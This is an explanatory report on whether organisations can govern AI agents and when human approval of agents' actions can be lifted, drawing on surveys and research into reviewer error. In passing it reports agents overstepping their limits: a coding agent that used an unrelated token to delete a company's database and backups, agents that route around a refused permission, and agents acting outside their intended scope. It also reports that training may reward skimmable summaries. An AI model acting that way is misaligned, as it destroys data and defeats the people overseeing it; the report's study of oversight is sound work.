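# Are organisations ready to delegate decisions to AI agents? Human approval, governance and the evidence for lifting it

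## What is the difference between governing an AI agent and approving its actions?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can take actions in other systems, such as paying a refund or changing a booking, as well as produce text. Many organisations that use agents require a person to approve each action before the agent carries it out, an arrangement called "human in the loop". Supporters consider this the responsible way to run software that people have little reason to trust yet. Critics say that firms often adopt it because they have never decided what the agent may do on its own, and that having a person approve actions all day hides this failure to decide. Judging between these views requires knowing what governing an agent includes besides approving its actions.

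### What it means to delegate a decision to an agent

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), says an agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out by logging into apps, running code, sending emails and moving data. Older automation did some of this too, but a programmer wrote the sequence of steps. In newer agents, a language model generates the control logic as it goes, as Boinodiris and Parker explain in *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, written for IBM, which sells both agents and tools for governing them. This means people have no list of the agent's possible actions to review.

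*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), written for IBM, describes an incident at the car rental platform PocketOS in April 2026. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's infrastructure provider. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The company lost its production database and the backups, and thirty hours later Crane was still working to restore service.

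Delegating a decision to an agent means letting the agent's choice take effect without a person making the choice again. A firm can do this to different degrees with the same software. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* contrasts an agent that may suggest a reply with one that may send it, and points out that a system might be safe for spotting a discrepancy in an invoice but unsuitable for changing a supplier's payment details. A firm may therefore trust an agent with one kind of decision and not another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the firm trusts the agent in general.

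A firm that delegates a decision to an AI agent remains liable for it. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot only produced text, whereas an agent might also have paid out the money.

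This section uses an invented example with illustrative figures. An online retailer runs an agent that reads each refund request and the order record, then decides whether to pay. It makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong, either paying customers who had no valid claim or refusing customers who did. An employee approves every decision before it takes effect. Formally, then, the retailer has delegated the preparation of refund decisions but not the decisions themselves.

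### In, on and out of the loop

A person can stand in three positions towards an agent's actions.

- Human in the loop: the agent cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. No refund leaves the retailer's account without a click.
- Human on the loop: the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. The refunds go out, and a supervisor follows the stream of payments with the power to halt it or claw one back.
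- Human out of the loop: nobody approves or watches the individual actions as they happen. The retailer learns about a bad refund from a complaint or a later audit, if at all.

One firm can use several of these at once. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget (*Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*) that in some of its internal processes, employees must sign off transactions an agent initiates, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. As trust in the agents grows, Cognizant moves more work to on-the-loop arrangements, where the agent proceeds and the system calls in a person when a transaction looks out of scope. Often a second agent flags these transactions.

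People use the terms loosely, which matters when comparing what firms say about themselves. *Avoiding the coming agentic disasters by creating an architecture for accountability*, from the IT company HCLTech, defines acting "with human-in-the-loop" as the agent executing and a human reviewing, which sounds more like being on the loop. Kathleen Hicks, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense quoted by the World Economic Forum (2026), takes the phrase to mean that someone in the chain of command must ultimately take responsibility, which is possible even if nobody approves any particular action. By contrast, the policy council of the computing society ACM describes agentic AI as software that works through multi-step tasks without step-by-step human approval, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. The retailer's refund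 agent barely fits that description.

### Approval as one control among several

Governing an agent, in the sense that matters here, means deciding four things in advance:

- what the agent may decide, and which systems and data it may touch;
- what evidence of its performance the organisation needs before it lets the agent act alone;
- who watches the agent's work, and what makes them step in;
- who answers for the results.

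An organisation that has written these down for an agent has given it a mandate. Approval by itself settles none of the four. Suppose the retailer's employee reaches the 614th request of the day, an $80 refund for a parcel that the carrier lists as delivered. Her yes or no does not settle whether the agent should handle $5,000 refunds, how many wrong decisions the retailer can tolerate, or who should be told if the illustrative 20 errors a day become 40. If the retailer has not decided whether customers get their money back when a "delivered" parcel is missing, she is also setting the refund policy herself, and a colleague on the next shift may set a different one.

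Many controls also work without an approver. Alongside human approval, Boinodiris and Parker list narrowing the set of actions open to the agent, making its default behaviour the least disruptive one, making its actions legible, having other AI systems monitor it, attributing each action reliably and being able to shut it down gracefully. Permissions are probably the most familiar of these to IT departments. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and he expects many jobs to need fewer, as Observer reports in *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). In the PocketOS case, an approver who saw a request to delete the storage volume would probably have refused it. A token without permission to delete volumes would also have stopped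 the agent, without relying on anyone's attention.

The difference also shows in the questions people ask after an incident. In *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, an article that promotes IBM's identity software, Slocum (2026) expects auditors, regulators and clients to ask who authorised a transaction, who owns the whole process, what the firm configured the agent to do and whether it did only that. A log of approvals helps answer the first question, but the others depend on someone having recorded who owns the process and what the agent was configured to do before it started work. Observer reports similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends naming the people responsible for each agent and keeping records of what it does.

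### Baumann's test

Peter Baumann's 2026 essay *Human in the Loop* proposes a way to test whether an organisation is governing its AI agents or only approving their actions. Baumann would ask the organisation what it would need before it trusted a given agent to make a given decision with no human in the loop. He expects a specific answer that covers evidence thresholds (results, fixed in advance, that the agent must reach), monitoring, the rules for escalating a case to a person with authority, and how critical the decision is. He writes that organisations that can give this answer for each of their agents "are building real AI governance", while those that cannot are using approval as a substitute for governance.

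Much of the essay's factual material is second-hand. Baumann takes the three control levels from a 2026 data and analytics conference held by Gartner, the research and advisory company. From the same conference, he reports that 23% of organisations are confident in their governance of generative AI, that AI that supports decisions is preferred two to one over AI that automates them, and that unsupervised deployments are forecast to stay below 10% of the total through 2028. He gives no sample sizes or survey wording, so these numbers are weak support for the argument, although the test doesn't depend on them.

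Baumann calls approval the mandatory starting position for every new agent, whatever the risk, and accepts that the law requires it for some regulated decisions, however good the agent's track record. He objects to requiring approval without saying what evidence would end the requirement. In his account, firms that do this tend to leave the requirement in place indefinitely, never get the benefit of automation, and wear down their approvers' attention (approval fatigue) until the review means little. He proposes five trust levels, from "Unknown" to "Assured", and monitoring can replace approval at the fourth, "Proven". An agent moves up a level when it has built up "sufficient" evidence. Although Baumann asks organisations to set evidence thresholds, he never says how much evidence is sufficient, even as an example.

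Both halves of Baumann's test look too strong as stated. Under the first, an organisation with an answer is governing. But the retailer could write down that it will lift approval once the refund agent has made 10,000 decisions with no more than 1% wrong (illustrative figures again), file the document and never measure anything. It would pass the test without governing the agent. Under the second, an organisation without an answer is using a substitute. But the retailer might have capped the agent's refunds at $100, named an owner who can suspend it and arranged for someone to check a sample of the log each week, without ever asking when approval should end. It would fail the test despite having most of what a mandate contains, so "unfinished" seems a fairer description of its governance than "substitute".

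The test also has to allow the answer "nothing would". A firm may conclude that a person should always take a certain decision because of the law or the size of the possible harm. If it has reasons for this, it has governed, even though it has set no condition for lifting the approval requirement. The claim is probably most useful as a diagnostic. A firm that has no answer to the question very likely hasn't thought about the matter and is relying on its approvers to make up for that. Baumann's closing prediction, that organisations which do make the decision will find their waiting agents "already ready to run", is an empirical claim, and he offers no evidence for it.

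### Amazon and IBM: keep the responsibility, drop most of the approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued against routine approval in a widely reported interview with the technology site The Register in June 2026. Human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", he said, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He argued that people are inconsistent, and that their performance goes from good to okay to poor when they face the same kind of request repeatedly.

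Brandwine calls Amazon's alternative "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, not that Eric acted himself. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes. Automated limits also constrain the agent: fixed rules against destructive actions, a ceiling on its privileges, and narrower permissions that the system generates for each task. The French and Romanian coverage includes a qualification missing from the English headlines. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* notes that Amazon does not want to abolish human oversight. According to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, the company would keep approval for when it is absolutely necessary and set much stricter limits on agents that can delete databases or transfer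 money. Those stricter limits would apply to the refund agent, since it transfers money.

Brandwine also said that an agent upgrading a database can fix on deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it then looks for another way to reach the same end, but explaining why the deletion would do damage works much better. If that is right, an approver who says only "no" blocks one action, and the agent may come back with a different one that looks more innocent in isolation.

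Amazon has a commercial interest in Brandwine's recommendations, which closely match the features of AWS's product AgentCore. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that AgentCore can give an agent its own identity, restrict its access, apply policies to its actions and record what it does. She added that customers who get both the agents' infrastructure and the controls from one provider need an independent way to test that the controls work.

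Amazon's own practice has been less one-sided than the interview suggests. In March 2026, after a run of outages, it began requiring a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which follows a Financial Times report, cites an internal briefing that listed among the causes a use of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". Amazon disputes part of this. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that incident had acted on bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Either way, Amazon reintroduced human approval when it was unsure of its safeguards. This need not contradict Brandwine, since a senior engineer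 reading a limited number of code changes is in a different position from someone clicking through hundreds of requests. But it does suggest that his argument is more about volume and routine than about approval itself.

CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) summarises IBM's position as human accountability, not human presence. The Next Web adds that IBM considers a human in the loop without such accountability at every stage a form of "liability laundering". When it announced an approval tool it had built with the security firms Yubico and Auth0, IBM rejected the idea that people should approve every action. It asks organisations to name the categories of action that need human authorisation, such as a $500,000 transaction, and wants cryptographic proof that the right person approved each such action. So IBM too sells a way of keeping people in the loop,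 but for fewer actions. In CIOL's *Building Responsible AI at Scale*, IBM responded to the suggestion that human review may become symbolic at scale by saying that business decisions still sit firmly with humans.

A 1979 IBM training manual, which the company's *AI decision-making* revisits, said that a computer cannot be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. IBM still holds that computers cannot be accountable; its head of responsible AI, Francesca Rossi, says in *The ethicist's rule* that the human being is the only accountable entity. But IBM no longer concludes that computers must never make management decisions. Its new position, according to Boinodiris and Parker, is that when oversight moves from in the loop to on the loop, the accountable party is whoever signs off on using the agent and any automated system that governs it.

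The Next Web and CXM both seem to overstate the agreement when they present Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM as having reached the same view. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud was talking about defence against cyberattacks, where he thinks a person is too slow to respond to an attacking agent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was talking about systems that learn from a company's workflows. Neither point has much bearing on whether a person should review an $80 refund that could wait an hour.

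A harder objection to Amazon and IBM is that naming an accountable owner can be as meaningless as clicking "approve". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that naming a single owner for an agent may only move the blame to the nearest employee, who signed the approval but had no part in the design, sees only some of the workings and could hardly have stopped it. In an IBM survey (2026) of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. David Hardoon, once chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, argues in *The 'human exception' in AI governance* (2026) that having a named person to blame feels cleaner, but that much of what results is "performative governance". The best reply comes from Donna Wilczek of the software vendor Basware, who told ITPro that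 accountability should follow ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake. On that view, the executive who approved the refund agent's role is accountable for that design, and the employee who approves its actions is accountable only for what she could have judged.

### The case for approval

One argument for human approval is that it is the sensible default while an agent is unproven. Erez Yalon of the security vendor Checkmarx told IT Brew, for *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), that many organisations lack the security maturity even to take on more employees safely, and that these are not ready to have AI control their security. David Boda, the chief security officer of Nationwide Building Society, would not let an agent lead his defences today, though he considers it his job to make that possible later. In an interview with TechTarget, Mike Kazmier of Banyan Software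 compared agents to brilliant five-year-olds who occasionally run in front of a car.

These people's positions do not follow neatly from their commercial interests. Checkmarx sells security products and wants to keep humans involved. Vodafone and PayPal are buyers, and their security chiefs argued the other side at the same conference. Emma Smith of Vodafone prefers automated controls that she can prove over time, and PayPal has already given up human-led defence in some cases where it has high confidence. Boda and PayPal may differ simply in how much evidence each has about its own systems. If so, prudence is a reason to require human approval for now but not much of a reason to require it permanently, and Baumann could accept all of that argument.

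The other argument for human approval is that someone with authority should take responsibility for a decision when it is made, even if the agent has a perfect track record. The World Economic Forum wants boards to build in "legible friction", meaning fixed pause points where a high-stakes action waits for a person, arguing that a firm cannot defend a decision it cannot explain. A separate opinion article on the Forum's site, *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, describes a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's decisions. She questions the model, flags suspect outputs and takes charge of correcting them. As evidence that this kind of oversight is useful, the article cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right to do so nearly nine times in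 ten.

That is a good result for the radiologists, but it covers only the cases in which they disagreed with the tool, not how often they agreed with it when it was wrong. They can also read a scan without the tool, and they have the standing to overrule it. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser whom TechTarget interviewed, thinks most people "in the loop" lack that standing. He wants a named person who can stop the process without being penalised. In the retailer illustration, the employee has 1,000 refunds to get through and may be able to stop a refund but not feel free to do so very often.

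Approval can also produce the evidence for ending it, a use both sides tend to overlook. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew that firms should log every decision an AI makes, have a person review whether they would have made the same one, and score how often the two agree. As the score approaches 100%, he said, people start to feel confident about removing the human. The refund desk could collect 1,000 such comparisons a day. But the score is only informative if the reviewer makes her own decision before she sees the agent's. An employee who approves everything would give the agent a score of 100% even on a day when, as in the illustration, it got 20 refunds wrong.

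## How confident are firms in their governance of generative AI?

Baumann's figure that 23% of organisations are confident in their governance of generative AI almost certainly comes from a mid-2025 survey. Gartner (2025) asked 360 IT leaders involved in rolling out generative AI tools about their organisation's ability to manage security and governance during the rollout, and 23% were very confident. Six days before publishing that result, Gartner (2025) reported, apparently from the same survey, that 13% strongly agreed they had the right governance structures to manage AI agents.

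Baumann's essay changes Gartner's 23% finding in three ways. It drops the word "very" from "very confident", but Gartner's release gives no breakdown of the other 77%, many of whom may have been fairly confident. It attributes the answers to organisations, although Gartner surveyed only IT leaders and other executives in the same organisations may disagree with them. It also broadens the subject. Gartner asked about introducing generative AI tools into a company's applications, which is very different from letting an agent pay refunds without approval.

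A figure of 6% from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* also changed as it was repeated. In the survey, 603 members of the magazine's audience, all involved in technology decisions, chose the statement that best described their organisation's trust in AI agents. Only 6% said their organisation fully trusted agents to run core processes from end to end, for example from finding a supplier to paying it. Another 43% said it trusted agents with limited or routine tasks, and 39% with supervised uses or complex processes outside the core, so 88% reported at least some trust. Workato's *Despite Soaring Investment in AI Study Finds Trust in AI to Autonomously*, a press release from one of the survey's two sponsors, gives the 6% without the word "fully". In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2025) kept "fully" but described the respondents as companies. The missing word matters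 because someone whose firm lets an agent run procurement while a person approves the large payments would probably have picked the "supervised" option.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. A later Deloitte article changed the meaning of this survey result by saying that approximately 80% lack mature capabilities such as clear boundaries for agents, real-time monitoring and audit trails. The original report recommends those three measures but doesn't say how many companies have each one. A company could have all three even if its managers don't consider its whole governance model mature.

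### The surveys side by side

Other surveys differ in what they measure and whom they ask. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores organisations on the firm's own maturity model. Deloitte asked chief financial officers how confident they were. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, surveyed people who manage data and AI for *The State of AI 2026* (2026). The newest results come from EY (2026), an IBM survey described in Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, and a survey involving the IT consultancy Avanade, described in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

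| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Question or measure | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, on tools | May–June 2025 | 360 IT leaders involved in generative AI rollouts | Confidence in managing security and governance when rolling out generative AI tools | 23% very confident | Gartner, which sells research and advice |
| Gartner, on agents | May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with 250 or more staff | Agreement that they have the right governance structures to manage agents | 13% strongly agree | Gartner |
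| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | July 2025 | 603 members of the magazine's audience | Which option "best describes your organization's current level of trust in agentic AI" | 6% fully trust agents with core processes | Workato and Amazon Web Services (sponsors) |
| Deloitte, enterprise survey | August–September 2025 | 3,235 leaders, from directors to board members, in 24 countries | (a) Mature governance model for agents (exact wording unpublished); (b) level of preparedness on risk and governance for adopting AI | (a) 21% yes; (b) 30% highly prepared | Deloitte, which sells consulting |
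| McKinsey | December 2025–January 2026 | People responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | McKinsey's score on a four-level maturity model | About 30% at level three or higher in strategy, governance and agent controls | McKinsey, which sells consulting |
| Deloitte, CFO survey | Second quarter of 2026 | 200 CFOs at North American organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Confidence in the organisation's current AI governance | 43% confident, 53.5% somewhat confident | Deloitte |
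| AvePoint | Published June 2026 | 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI | Confidence in preventing unauthorised access to data | Over four in five very or extremely confident | AvePoint paid; Osterman Research ran it |
| EY | July–August 2026 | 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents | Ability to monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all agents | 6% report all three | EY, with Oxford Economics |
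| IBM, in Market Business News | September 2026 | 3,221 executives at organisations with 1,000 or more staff in Europe and the Gulf | Whether governance is designed to scale with agent deployment | 37% yes | IBM paid; Censuswide ran it |
| Avanade, in Help Net Security | Published November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Whether the organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% yes | Vanson Bourne, with Avanade |

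Nearly all of these firms sell advice or software for fixing weak governance, so they have a commercial reason to find it. That probably influences which numbers reach the headlines, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the answer scale. Of Deloitte's 200 finance chiefs, 43% were confident and 96.5% were at least somewhat confident, so a news story could accurately report either figure. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports on a survey by OneTrust, another seller of governance software. About three-quarters of respondents were confident that they could carry out governance activities, but only 29% to 33% reported the highest level of confidence.

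The survey results are much closer when only the top answer is counted. The share is 23% for Gartner, around 30% for OneTrust, 32% for AvePoint (those who were "extremely confident") and 43% for Deloitte's finance chiefs, assuming that "confident" was the top of their scale. The questions still differed, but comparing Gartner's 23% with AvePoint's "over four in five" exaggerates the gap, because AvePoint's figure combines the top two answers.

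Confidence also varies with the respondent's job. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Veeam in which CEOs were far more confident than their security and information chiefs that the company had a complete picture of the AI systems in use. In Deloitte's CFO survey, 19% of the finance chiefs said they had the greatest responsibility for AI governance, so they were rating their own work. Another 33% said this responsibility lay with the chief information security officer. A finance chief rating a security chief's controls may know what they cost but have little idea whether an agent's permissions match its job. This may partly explain why finance chiefs seem more confident than Gartner's IT leaders, although the different scales and the year between the surveys could explain it just as well.

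Differences in company size also make the surveys harder to compare. In the Avanade survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion said they needed a better approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI, compared with 70% of larger companies. Gartner's sample included organisations with as few as 250 employees, while Deloitte's finance chiefs all worked at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion.

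Firms rate their governance of agents lower than their governance of AI tools in general. Two of the surveys asked the same people about both, so differences in job, company and date don't affect the comparison. Gartner's figure was 23% for generative AI tools and 13% for agents. In Deloitte's survey, 30% reported being highly prepared on risk and governance, while 21% reported having a mature model for agents. The two questions in each survey were worded differently, so the gap of about ten points is only a rough guide to how much harder firms find agents to govern.

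Confidence is a person's expectation that things will go well, whereas maturity is supposed to describe what the organisation has in place. Deloitte's 21% depends on what respondents understood by "mature", and McKinsey's 30% depends on where it drew the line for level three on a score calculated from people's answers. In OneTrust's survey, three-quarters were confident, but only 17% chose the highest level of maturity for their organisation, and 5% said that coordination and accountability were defined across the AI lifecycle. These answers are compatible because people can be confident in each governance activity and still doubt that the activities form a system.

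In the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services report, 12% of respondents considered their risk and governance controls fully ready to support agents in core processes. This figure is more relevant to confidence in governance than the 6% who fully trust agents, because a company may govern an agent very well and still have good reasons not to hand it all of procurement.

The surveys therefore do not establish a trend. The figures of 23% in 2025 and 43% in 2026 do not show that confidence nearly doubled, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. Even in a random sample of 200, a result of 43% would also have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

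Comparisons over time are safer within a single survey series. In Deloitte's, the share of companies highly prepared on risk and governance rose by six percentage points in a year. McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but McKinsey added agent governance to its model in 2026, so the two averages may not be comparable. Both series suggest that firms see some improvement in their own governance, from a low base.

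### Does confidence track performance?

AvePoint's survey comes nearest to testing whether confident firms have fewer incidents. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 82.7% of the survey's respondents were very or extremely confident of preventing unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had experienced at least one AI-related incident of this kind in the previous 12 months. AvePoint suggests that confidence may itself be a sign of risk, because people become confident when they have a policy or have completed a pilot, while incidents depend on which controls work.

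That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that confidence is a warning sign, because AvePoint gives no incident rate for the roughly 17% of respondents who were less confident. Their rate could be higher or lower than that of the confident. In the only comparison AvePoint provides, the extremely confident were ten percentage points less likely than the very confident to have had an incident. The groups contained roughly 240 and 380 people respectively, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Still, high confidence doesn't guarantee against incidents, since more than half of the extremely confident respondents had one.

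AvePoint calls its research independent, but Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) labels the same study as commissioned by AvePoint. This is a reason to be careful with AvePoint's interpretation, especially as its report argues for the kind of software AvePoint sells.

A survey by the security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA shows more clearly how firms' beliefs differ from their practice. According to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 92% of the organisations were confident in their governance frameworks and 94% trusted that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced that limit. At 65% of the organisations, an agent had acted outside its intended scope. If these are all shares of the same sample, at least 61% trusted in a limit they did not enforce, and at least 57% were confident in their framework despite an incident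 or near miss of this kind. Cequence also benefits from such findings, but the enforcement figure at least concerns what firms do, which an outsider could check.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of performance, because the surveys count such different things. About 8% of organisations reported AI incidents to McKinsey. In AvePoint's survey, 88.4% had experienced at least one security breach caused by agents, and in EY's, 99% had experienced an agent issue or near miss. EY includes incorrect actions that were blocked before they had any effect, and it didn't measure severity. With 99% of organisations affected, its measure cannot distinguish well-governed organisations from badly governed ones. McKinsey reports that confidence in organisations' response to incidents has declined, but only around 40 of its roughly 500 organisations reported any incidents.

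Better monitoring can make a firm look worse on such measures. If the invented retailer never audits its refunds, it can truthfully report no known incidents, while a competitor that samples its refunds every week will have some to report. AvePoint found that 21.1% of respondents did not know whether people in their organisation were using unsanctioned tools to create agents. Those organisations are unlikely to have a full count of such agents' errors.

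Comparing firms by their controls seems more informative than comparing them by their confidence. EY compared the 6% of organisations that said they could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents with the rest. Where an agent had taken an incorrect action, 77% of the 6% group had stopped every such action before it took effect, against 62% of the others. The 6% were also more willing to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%). ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* covers an IBM study in which organisations that built controls directly into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents.

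Both results fit the view that working controls can partly replace approval, but neither proves it. EY notes that its findings show correlation and rely on self-reported answers. A manager who describes the firm's controls generously may describe its results generously too. Weak monitoring could bias the answers the other way, because a firm that missed some wrong actions may believe it stopped them all. The 6% is only about 105 organisations, which may differ from the rest in budget and skill as much as in their controls.

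### Has anyone asked about each agent?

Baumann's test concerns a particular agent making a particular decision, whereas most of these surveys concern a whole organisation. EY comes closest to his question. It reports that 52% of organisations apply live monitoring to most or all of their agents and that 65% can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Capable human judgment covers most or all agents at 62% of them, but only 23% apply it consistently to every agent. (This 23% has nothing to do with Gartner's.)

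Two other surveys examined whether firms know which agents they have. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), by the identity software company Okta, covers more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of agents, but 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about.

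Escalation gets little attention in these surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% of organisations let agents work autonomously on low-risk tasks and have people review higher-risk actions. Monitoring was mostly periodic (59%), and the Alliance describes the result as a model based on checkpoints and escalation. This describes how cases reach people in general, but does not show how many firms have named the person who receives an alarm about a given agent or defined what triggers it. EY lists a tested exception process among its criteria for effective oversight, but its published results do not show how many organisations have one.

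The results from the autumn of 2026 don't fill the gap. IBM's figure of 37% concerns whether governance can scale with the number of agents, so it reflects executives' judgement of a design. Avanade's 87% is harder to interpret, because almost anyone would agree that their firm needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The question also combines the three, so people who want more approval would say yes, as would those who want to replace approval with monitoring. A more revealing result from the same survey is that 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

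None of these surveys reports how many firms have set an evidence threshold for at least one agent, so the share that would pass Baumann's test is unknown. Okta's result suggests that the share is below half if the test covers every agent, because a firm that can't say what its agents may do now is unlikely to have stated what evidence would let them do more. Even that estimate is uncertain, since someone outside the security department may know what the agents are allowed to do.

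A firm could also score well in the surveys and still fail the test. If the refund agent is the invented retailer's only agent, the retailer could tell EY that it applies human judgment to every agent, which would place it among the 23%. Its finance chief could tell Deloitte that he is confident because a person approves every refund. Neither answer would reveal that nobody at the retailer has decided how few errors the agent would have to make before it could issue refunds without approval.

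## Does a human approver make an agent's decisions safer?

The hypothetical retailer's finance chief is confident because an employee approves every refund. Whether his confidence is justified depends on her catch rate (the share of the agent's wrong decisions she stops) and on how many right decisions she refuses by mistake. The retailer has measured neither. Research on people who check machines suggests that her catch rate is probably low, though reviewers in some other jobs do much better.

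### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, can affect a reviewer who is neither tired nor rushed. When the refund agent recommends paying $80 for a missing parcel and gives a plausible reason, the employee starts from that recommendation and looks for an objection. She would have started from the carrier's delivery record if she had opened the file first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related bias called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

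Approval fatigue builds over a shift. After 600 harmless requests, the employee expects the next one to be harmless too, and she is usually right. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people decide what to permit an agent, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If the employee handles all 1,000 requests in an eight-hour shift, she has less than 29 seconds for each.

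Even an attentive reviewer can lack the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts often show a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and later asks to send it. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. The retailer's employee would be in the same position if her screen showed one claim for a missing parcel but not the customer's seven earlier ones.

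Other reviewers see the error but don't feel free to refuse. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 of the human resources and banking professionals from their experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Even a refusal may achieve little. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

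Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to review well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". A firm automates the routine work and leaves an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's skills decline because she seldom uses them, but the failures she has to handle are unusual and demand the most skill. On the refund desk, an experienced employee would slowly forget how to investigate a claim, and a new one might never learn.

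Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers sometimes train or evaluate agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training can teach agents to write more of them, which makes careful review less likely. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' accounts of their own work. It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate that people who approve agents' actions lose skill, but nobody seems to have measured this over months or years.

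### What happens when the machine is wrong

The broadest recent evidence on automation bias is Romeo and Conti's (2025) *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 quantitative studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested score beside them. The least experienced group's accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In another study, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among specialists in training and from about 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

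The mammogram study did not measure how accurate the radiologists were without help. Correct suggestions may have raised their accuracy, in which case the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. Neither study's gap shows that doctors do worse overall with a machine's advice, because that depends on how often the machine is right. Romeo and Conti searched for studies that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so their collection probably over-represents researchers who expected to find such effects.

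Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, on employment decisions, participants followed the AI system's advice mostly when it matched their stereotypes. Gaudeul and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found something similar in a larger experiment. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well in an earlier task.

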